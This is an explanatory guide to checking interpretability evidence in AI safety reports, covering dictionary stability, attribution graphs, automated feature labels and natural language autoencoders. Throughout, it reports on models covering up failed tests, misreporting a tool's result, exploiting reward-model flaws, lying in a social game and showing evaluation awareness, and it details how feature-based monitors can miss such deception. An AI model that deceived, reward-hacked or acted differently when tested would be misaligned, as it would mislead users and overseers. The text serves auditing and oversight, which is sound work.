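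In one study, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a large dictionary to see whether those directions had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A "deception" feature could also be a combination, made up of false statements, hidden actions and the assistant's own voice. Another dictionary might give each of these its own feature without either dictionary being wrong.

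Feature splitting is a related problem, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". If a "deception" feature split into one for lying to users and one for lying to graders, each might match the original only moderately.

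Peng and colleagues think the broad features return if the dictionary grows further. They found cases where a feature for an initial letter got worse in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features per token, so too strict a limit may cause much of the splitting. This is another reason for the reviewer to use the developer's sparsity setting as well as its dictionary size.

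Dictionaries can also disagree because they have more features than the data has concepts. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 features on it. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77, because each had several good candidates for the same true feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, but the dictionaries divide that region differently. A feature that seems to be missing from one dictionary may therefore still be present as a combination of others.

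### How dictionaries can share a mistake

Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove they are right, because they all learn under similar pressures. The clearest example is feature absorption, which SAEBench tests for. Chanin and colleagues studied a "starts with S" feature that did not activate on the word "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction and supplied that information to the model instead.

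Sparsity training favors this arrangement because one combined direction incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, as in the earlier example of rebuilding the activation (3, 4). So the SAE learns to switch off the "starts with S" feature whenever "short" appears.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four known features, and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. If a narrower feature for faking test results had absorbed part of a "deception" feature, new dictionaries trained with the same sparsity settings might reproduce both the "deception" feature and its gap. The features would then match closely, but the "deception" feature would still not activate when the model faked test results, which is the kind of deception the reviewer was worried about.

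Dictionaries trained on the same text can also share a mistake. If most of the deceptive transcripts involve hidden files, every dictionary may learn a feature for hidden files, and somebody may label it "deception". Changing the seed won't reveal the problem. The reviewer should train at least one extra dictionary with a different design and another on different text, and expect fewer matches from both.

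### Testing a match by intervention

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that two features have the same effect on the model. Li (2026) tested this on two image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a feature, recorded how the model's output changed, then removed its match from a second dictionary instead. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

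Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In one setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used a dictionary with random directions. Li set the pass mark and the random-direction control before running the main comparisons, and marked every later analysis as an addition, which is the practice described in step 2.

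The mathematics explains why a match at 0.7 can be a weak one. Comparing what two features add to the activations over many tokens, the squared difference as a share of the first feature's contribution is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their strengths agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with perfect agreement in timing ($\rho = 1$) and the most favourable ratio ($r = c$), this can't fall below $1 - c^2$. At a cosine of 0.7, at least 51% of the first feature's contribution is unaccounted for. To get below 25%, which corresponds to Li's pass mark, the cosine has to be at least 0.87.

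A reviewer with stored activations and the developer's feature can calculate this figure without running the model. In Li's main tests, it correctly predicted whether a pair would pass in about 99% of cases. But results from image models may not carry over to chat models. Safety claims are also usually about a particular behaviour rather than the whole output, so a pair could fail Li's test and still change that behaviour in the same way.

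The reviewer should also measure how the feature affects the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, suggests checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect is limited to that concept.

### An example with three dictionaries

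Suppose a developer reports that a "deception" feature was active while its model covered up a failed test. The reviewer sets the threshold for a match at 0.7 and trains three dictionaries with different seeds. The closest features in them have cosines of 0.85, 0.42 and 0.78 with the developer's feature. The reviewer then asks the developer to suppress each of the four features in 200 situations that tempt the model to hide a failure, with the features mixed unlabeled among random directions. The model normally hides the failure 30% of the time. Suppressing the developer's own feature cuts this to 12%, and suppressing random directions leaves it at about 30%. All these figures are invented, and the fourth column applies the $1 - c^2$ formula to the cosines.

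| Dictionary | Cosine | Correlation of firing | Smallest possible mismatch | Cover-ups when suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.81 | 28% | 14% |
| B | 0.42 | 0.33 | 82% | 28% |
| C | 0.78 | 0.49 | 39% | 21% |

Dictionary A is good evidence that the pattern exists. A separate run produced a similar direction that is active on similar text, and suppressing it has nearly the same effect on cover-ups. The match would still narrowly fail a test as strict as Li's, so the reviewer shouldn't treat the two features as interchangeable.

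Dictionary C passes the threshold, but its feature is often active on different tokens from the feature being tested. The reviewer reads the transcripts where the two differ and finds that C's feature is inactive in coding sessions, where a narrower feature is active instead. This looks like absorption and would explain the smaller effect on cover-ups. Without the correlation, the reviewer would have counted C as a second clean match.

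The best feature in dictionary B is probably a different feature rather than a weaker version of the developer's. When Song and colleagues had a language model compare the labels of matched features, pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1 out of 10 for similarity, compared with 8.3 for closer pairs. But the pattern may be split across several features in B. For example, four features at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.42 to the developer's direction, could combine into a direction with a cosine of 0.84. The reviewer should test such combinations, though they may not help much, because combining several features hardly increased the number of passes in Li's experiments.

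How much should B's failure count against the claim? The reviewer can estimate this by running the same test on some of the developer's harmless features that have well-established meanings and are about as rare. Suppose 70% of those have a match in a new dictionary, and the null baseline suggests that an accidental feature would have one 10% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by 7, and a failure multiplies them by

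$$\frac{1-0.7}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Two matches and one failure together multiply the odds by about 16. If only 30% of the comparable features reappeared, one failure would multiply the odds by 0.78, which is very little evidence, and three failures would only about halve them. A failed match on a rare feature therefore can't refute the developer's claim.

This calculation assumes that the dictionaries fail independently, so it overstates the evidence if they share a mistake. It also applies only to whether the pattern exists. All three dictionaries could contain the same feature that detects secretive-looking commands, and "deception" would still be the wrong label. The suppression results provide separate evidence that the pattern influences cover-ups, but only in the 200 situations tested. A match doesn't support a claim that deception was absent elsewhere, because the reviewer's feature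 may miss the same cases as the developer's.

Three runs are also too few to measure stability precisely. Two matches out of three are compatible with a true reappearance rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Even three out of three would be compatible with a rate as low as 29%, while ten out of ten would raise that limit to about 69%.

The developer is best placed to do the extra runs, since it already has the activations and the training code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their features are across seeds. A developer could do this for each feature that a system card relies on, without releasing any activations, and give the reviewer the seeds and logs to check. It could also follow Gerasimov and colleagues, who built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that appeared most often, with little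 loss of copying accuracy. But such a dictionary might leave out a rare deception feature, so the developer should also save and search the features that were left out.

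## Checking a published attribution graph

Retraining a dictionary can show that a feature reflects a real pattern in the model. Developers use attribution graphs to support a stronger claim, that certain features led to a particular output through certain intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for drawing these graphs and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

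The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), gives a simple example in which Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph should help show whether Haiku computes "Texas" as an intermediate step or has memorised a link between the two cities.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. In the cross-layer kind, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitation of that layer's MLP and every later one:

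$$\hat{y}_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{k\to \ell}\,a_k$$

Here $\hat{y}_\ell$ approximates layer $\ell$'s MLP output, $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read layer $k$, and $W_{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions those features write into layer $\ell$. One feature can then replace a chain of similar ones, which makes the graph shorter.

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by its imitation. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's output and its imitation's output. They add each difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the model's internal rescaling and its attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes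 from each earlier one.

The local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes correct whatever the features get wrong. The match isn't evidence that the features are right, since a useless transcoder would match just as well.

Once everything else is frozen, the links into a feature, including those from error nodes and prompt tokens, add up to a total that determines whether the feature is active. Researchers calculate the link between two features much as in the earlier formula for features at the same token, but they also count routes through the frozen attention, which can connect features at different tokens.

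Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the links responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 links.

Finally, people group similar features into supernodes and draw arrows between them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. In the finished Dallas diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which helps produce "Austin". The graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

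### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes. To calculate them, researchers usually ignore the signs of the link weights and rescale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the rescaled weights along a path to get its influence.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. A node that gets only some of its input from error nodes therefore still receives partial credit.

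Suppose the output has a link of weight 3 from feature A and a link of weight −2 from an error node. Ignoring the signs, it takes 0.6 of its input from A and 0.4 from error. Feature A takes half its input from the prompt and half from a second error node. Only one path runs from the prompt to the output, so the replacement score is

$$0.6\times 0.5=0.30$$

Completeness also needs a weight for the output itself. In their pruning code, Ameisen and colleagues give each output token a weight equal to its probability. Applying that rule here, with a probability of 1, the output has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.6. Prompt tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so they don't enter the average:

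$$\frac{1\times0.6+0.6\times0.5}{1+0.6}=\frac{0.9}{1.6}\approx0.56$$

Small changes in the calculation make a big difference to the result. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative links to zero as an alternative to ignoring their signs. In the toy graph, that would remove the error node's link to the output.

| Calculation | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore signs; average over nodes that have inputs | 0.30 | 0.56 |
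| Ignore signs; count nodes without inputs as fully explained | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Set negative links to zero; average over nodes that have inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A reviewer should therefore ask for the code as well as the scores.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the research model in which the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score fell much further because errors multiply along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, only about half the influence remains after three steps.

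Cross-layer transcoders therefore score better partly because their paths are shorter, but a shorter path can be less accurate. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain, so the better-scoring graph omits the layer-by-layer reinforcement even if it does occur in the original model.

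The scores can also get worse while other measures of quality improve. In a review by researchers at five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The gap between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### How often the method works

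Without the error corrections, the best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues don't give an equivalent figure for Haiku, but its transcoder copied activations less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

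Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample, so a reviewer should ask how many graphs a developer drew before choosing one to publish. Because the success rate is low, failing to find a deceptive mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the local replacement model reacts to changes in the same way as the original, by disturbing both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a claim about a long chain of features needs more support than a claim about neighbouring features.

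### What a reader can check from the graph alone

Someone who has only a diagram of supernodes can do little more than compare the arrows with the developer's description. A full graph, with link weights, feature strengths and examples of the text that activates each feature, allows several useful checks:

- Recalculate the scores after pruning, counting the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87.
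- Look for error nodes near the step that matters. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. They couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.
- Compare the highlighted path with the paths left out of the diagram. A path can be real but responsible for only a small part of the output.
- Split up the supernodes. If some members push the output up and others push it down, a single arrow is misleading.

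The reader also needs to know which version of the graph the scores describe. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their hand-made diagrams, which leave out necessary but dull features such as "this is a math problem". Neuronpedia does score grouped diagrams, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), but credits only the features in the groups. The same prompt can therefore have several "completeness" scores.

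*DifFRACT* (2026), a method for image-generating models, offers a better way to report what an attribution graph is missing. It separates the influence that the transcoders failed to reproduce from the influence of features that the researchers didn't trace further. If most of the missing influence comes from those features, tracing more of them would help. Otherwise, the developer needs better transcoders.

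Each graph normally explains one token, which makes it hard to use for checking safety claims about long sessions. If a model covers up a failed test, it may write "all tests passed" long after whatever caused the false report. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) addresses this with features that describe a whole turn of a conversation. On 300 conversations of two to six turns, features trained jointly for whole turns and single tokens scored better than ordinary token features added up afterwards, although they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. These conversations were much shorter than many coding sessions.

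### Missing attention and silent features

A graph can score well and still miss the important part of a computation. Because researchers freeze the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)" in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention, which the method freezes. Frozen attention isn't an error node, so neither score reflects this gap. Researchers have since extended the method to cover attention, so a reviewer should check which version the developer used.

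The standard graph also leaves out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. When the model makes up an answer, the suppressed feature may be the most important part of the explanation, but it won't appear in the graph. A model might similarly lie because something has suppressed a feature that would normally make it report a problem. Researchers can look for suppressed features by comparing the graph with one from a similar prompt where the model behaves honestly.

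### Repeating the method on an open model

Hanna and Piotrowski led the development of the free circuit-tracer library during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library draws graphs, lets users group features, and runs experiments on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's circuit-tracing tool also uses the library. When Anthropic released it, the company also published graphs it hadn't yet analysed. These are useful practice for reviewers because nobody chose them for having a convincing explanation.

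PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the download page for a separately maintained copy of the library, lists transcoders for larger models, including Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. It also lists three sets for Gemma-2-2B, one ordinary and two cross-layer. A reviewer could draw the same graph with each set and check whether the main path appears every time. A path that appears with only one set may be a product of those transcoders.

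Pruning settings need the same kind of test. The PyPI version keeps links responsible for 98% of the influence by default, but the example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses 95%. A conclusion that depends on this choice is not reliable enough for a safety report.

Reviewers can also compare many graphs without interpreting every feature. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does this to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. It uses a classifier whose inputs are graph statistics such as the number of active features and the influence of the error nodes.

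None of this tests a graph of Claude, for which the reviewer needs the developer's transcoders or enough access to train new ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. Training also requires activations from every layer, so stored activations from a single layer aren't enough.

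### Experiments on the original model

Only experiments on the original model can show that it uses the mechanism in the graph. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route because the graph led to a specific, correct prediction about the output.

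They also studied the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. After writing a poem, this model tended to add an unrequested verse about it. The graph linked this habit to features representing the flaws, and suppressing those features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

In another test, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The path from the same reward-model features was weak in the graph, and most of the influence came from general cooking features. Yet suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak path can still determine which of two answers the model gives, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss it without an experiment.

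Some apparent confirmations of a graph are almost automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating feature C, and C promoting a word. When researchers suppress A, B usually falls because the experiment relies on the same fixed weights they used to calculate the link from A to B. Checking whether C and the word also change is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's actual output the most important evidence.

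A reviewer should also ask how the developer chose the intervention settings. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, instead of turning them off, to change the output. These choices can make an effect look larger than it would with settings fixed in advance. A fair null baseline would use random groups of features, with the same search over layers and equally strong interventions.

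Their experiments also froze the attention patterns. The reviewer should ask for at least one run in which attention can change, as it does when people use the model.

### The graph in the Opus 4.6 system card

Anthropic used an attribution graph in the Opus 4.6 card to investigate a possible lie. In an automated audit, a tool gave the model the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception made Anthropic suspect that the model had intended to deceive.

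The graph suggested what Anthropic calls a "more benign explanation". The model had already calculated 491 while reading the question. When it reported the result, one mechanism promoted a number ending in 92, from the tool, but it was outweighed by another that promoted a number ending in 91, from the earlier calculation. Anthropic concluded that the substitution came from attention to the earlier calculation "rather than any intentional deception".

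The graph supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows where the number came from, but a model deliberately deceiving the user would also have had to get 491 from somewhere. It matters more why the model used its own calculation when it was supposed to report the tool's result. The answer depends on attention, which the standard method doesn't explain. The card cites Anthropic's later work on attention for its method, so the full graph may explain more, but Anthropic published only a schematic.

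Its account of the episode gives neither score and doesn't describe suppressing either mechanism. The scores in *Circuit Tracing* don't apply to this graph, because Anthropic built it with a different kind of dictionary, a weakly causal crosscoder. An obvious experiment would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model reports 492.

Anthropic also includes evidence that complicates the benign reading. Deception features became active after the model wrote 491, and the activation oracle's output described a deceptive response. Overall, Anthropic thinks the model inserted the number because of its earlier calculation, then recognised that the statement was misleading. Anyone who cites the graph as evidence of an innocent mistake should also mention the second part of that view.

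An outside reviewer can test part of this explanation with ordinary access to Opus 4.6. If the false report depends on an answer the model has already worked out, false reports should be rarer on problems too hard to solve without the tool. The reviewer could give the model a hundred easy problems and a hundred very hard ones, with a wrong tool result for each, and count how often it misreports the result in each group.

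## Checking automatically written feature labels and explanations

Attribution graphs, feature rankings and monitoring results all depend on feature labels, which a language model usually writes. A dictionary can have millions of features, so people can't read the evidence for each one. A reviewer therefore has to find out how the developer made the labels and how strongly a good explanation score supports them.

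### How a language model writes a label

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method for writing labels automatically. They used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons (individual MLP units) in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated it, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the passages had in common.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to SAEs. They ran ten million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. Then they showed another language model 40 short passages per feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the feature. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

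Each passage was 32 tokens long, so Paulo and colleagues expected the method to do badly on features that respond to patterns across longer text, which might include a cover-up. Rare features are also a problem. In one large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in the ten million tokens, though this fell to 1% with text closer to the dictionary's training data.

### Three ways to score a label

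Bills and colleagues scored neuron labels by simulation. A language model uses the label to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. In detection, a language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads the label and passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

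Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to the word "secret" only when someone is hiding information, but its label is just "the word 'secret'". The label could do well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but it would do worse on detection if the test included harmless passages about secret recipes.

### Why a label can be precise and still miss most of the activity

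A label can be treated as a prediction of when the feature will be active. Its precision is the share of passages fitting the label that also activate the feature. Its recall is the share of passages activating the feature that also fit the label. The table gives invented counts for a feature labelled "lying to the user", tested on 10,000 passages.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
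|---|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the label | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Passage doesn't fit | 82 | 9,898 | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages, and its label fits 18 of those and two others. The label's precision is 18/20, or 90%, but its recall is only 18/100, or 18%. If the ten strongest activations are among the 18, a test on those ten and ten random passages will give the label a perfect score more than nine times in ten. The test will rarely include any of the other 82 passages, where the feature is active for some other reason.

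Low recall undermines a claim that uses an active feature as evidence that the model was lying. In this example, 82% of the feature's activity has nothing to do with lying to the user. Precision matters more when a developer uses an inactive feature as evidence that the model wasn't lying, because precision is the share of lies on which the feature activates. Readers can't tell recall and precision apart if the developer reports only one combined score.

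Paulo and colleagues found the same problem in real labels. Labels written from only the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but missed more of the weaker activations. To expose this, they scored each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of strengths, and 100 non-activating passages.

### How often high-scoring labels are wrong

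*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels from Bills and colleagues that had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each label, the researchers generated sentences with words that fit the label and searched a large body of text for other sentences that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

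Among these labels, a higher simulation score didn't go with better results. The score came from just ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "year 2000 and 2001" that responds only to "2000". If "2001" appears in 0.1% of passages, the chance that at least one of the five random passages exposes the mistake is

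$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

They also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affected the model's answers. On most tasks, changing the neurons with relevant labels had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones.

These results concern neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features get significantly higher label scores than neurons, but the sampling problem applies to both. Vague labels are also a problem for both. Huang and colleagues also complained that more than 30% of the labels contained the vague phrase "related to". *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tries to reduce this vagueness by writing labels in a structured language.

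### Good scores from models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without describing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

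The scores from the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for smaller models. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's usual input numbers with new random ones every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The random-network control suggests how a label can describe text accurately without reflecting a concept the network has learned. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly.

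Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores missed. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

measures how widely the activity is spread. It is 0 for a feature active on a single token and 4 for one spread evenly over 16. Features from random models tended to have low entropy, while the entropy of the trained models' features rose in later layers.

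A reviewer can calculate a feature's entropy from a table of tokens and activation strengths. A "deception" feature with an entropy near zero is probably a keyword detector. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the control's features had high entropy too. Heap and colleagues claim that good average scores can't establish that SAEs find something real in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real.

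### Deception labels that failed when models lied

*The Secret Agenda*, whose Gemma Scope results came up earlier, also tested whether deception features control lying. Each model received the transcript of a social game in which it held a secret role, and other players then asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

The researchers suppressed and strengthened more than 100 features with deception-related labels in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. Suppressing features labelled as about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

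The labels may be wrong, or the model may spread its lying across so many features that changing one makes little difference. The researchers call the findings preliminary and ran as few as two trials on some models. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't accept a feature as a deception detector based on its label alone.

In a second experiment, with 149 prompts about insider trading, the combined activity of unlabelled features separated replies that made the trade from refusals. The features that differed most in one dictionary had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may have responded only to the presence of a trade in the reply, which wouldn't help much in detecting a lie in ordinary prose.

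### How stable the newer scores are

Detection and fuzzing let researchers test more passages, but the scores still vary a lot. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) relabelled and rescored features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

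The numerator is the variation in scores between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means the features keep their scores, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives their results for Apertus-8B, an open model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
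| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the labels | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the same label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Average scores across all features barely changed from one random draw to another, but the rankings of individual features did change. With simulation and detection scoring, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. A developer's average score can therefore be repeatable even when the score of its "deception" feature depends mostly on the draw.

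The fuzzing results conflict with earlier advice from Paulo and colleagues, who recommended both tests and found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection). But a score that changes when someone rewords the label is a poor basis for judging a single feature, so a reviewer should give more weight to detection.

Larger samples should also help. If a label's true recall is 80%, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with ten passages and 4 points with 100. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the layer and the scoring model fixed, so they may have missed further sources of variation.

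### How Anthropic trains a natural language autoencoder

A reviewer can test a feature's single label on many texts, but can't validate an NLA's description once and reuse it, because the NLA writes a new one for every activation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model that writes the text is called the activation verbalizer, and the model that rebuilds the activation is called the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activation it rebuilds.

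Training has two stages. In the first stage, Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be thinking at the end of each. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation. The variance explained, calculated the same way as for a dictionary, typically rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 after the second.

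### What the evaluation-awareness figures mean

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of destructive coding and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

To get these figures, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and a language model graded each description. They counted a transcript as positive if the grader flagged at least one of its descriptions. If the grader had an independent probability $f$ of wrongly flagging each description, it would wrongly flag a transcript with probability $1-(1-f)^{50}$, which is about 5% when $f$ is 0.1%.

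The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rare there, but coding sessions are a fairer comparison for a coding benchmark. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts at Anthropic (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The benchmark's 26% is still above that range, but the gap is smaller than the comparison with "under 1%" in real conversations suggests.

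Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to change the model's evaluation awareness. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. The researchers recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

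Some of the awareness may come from the verbalizer. It began as a copy of Claude, so it might recognise a benchmark from details in an activation even if the original model hadn't. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". Making a prompt more realistic removes clues for the verbalizer as well as for the model. The steering result shows that the verbalizer can read a signal the researchers insert, but not that every mention of a test comes from such a signal.

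### Evidence that NLA text is faithful

The best support for NLAs comes from predictions that researchers could check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages, the NLA text mentioned the language well before the model used it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in it with translated prompts but untranslated replies.

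The researchers also edited NLA text and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. In one experiment, the instructions promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers much more often, and steering with random directions had a weaker effect. An outsider would struggle to repeat this because the original behaviour didn't appear reliably through the public API.

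The researchers also repeated the auditing game with the model trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, automated auditors with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, according to Anthropic, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLAs helped, but auditors using them still failed at least 85% of the time. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model didn't mention reward models, so a developer's choice of layer can determine what a reviewer sees.

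### Invented details and missing thoughts

NLA explanations often contain made-up claims. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA explanation included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme of a text were true 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They could check only claims about the text, but a safety report is more likely to rely on claims about what the model was thinking.

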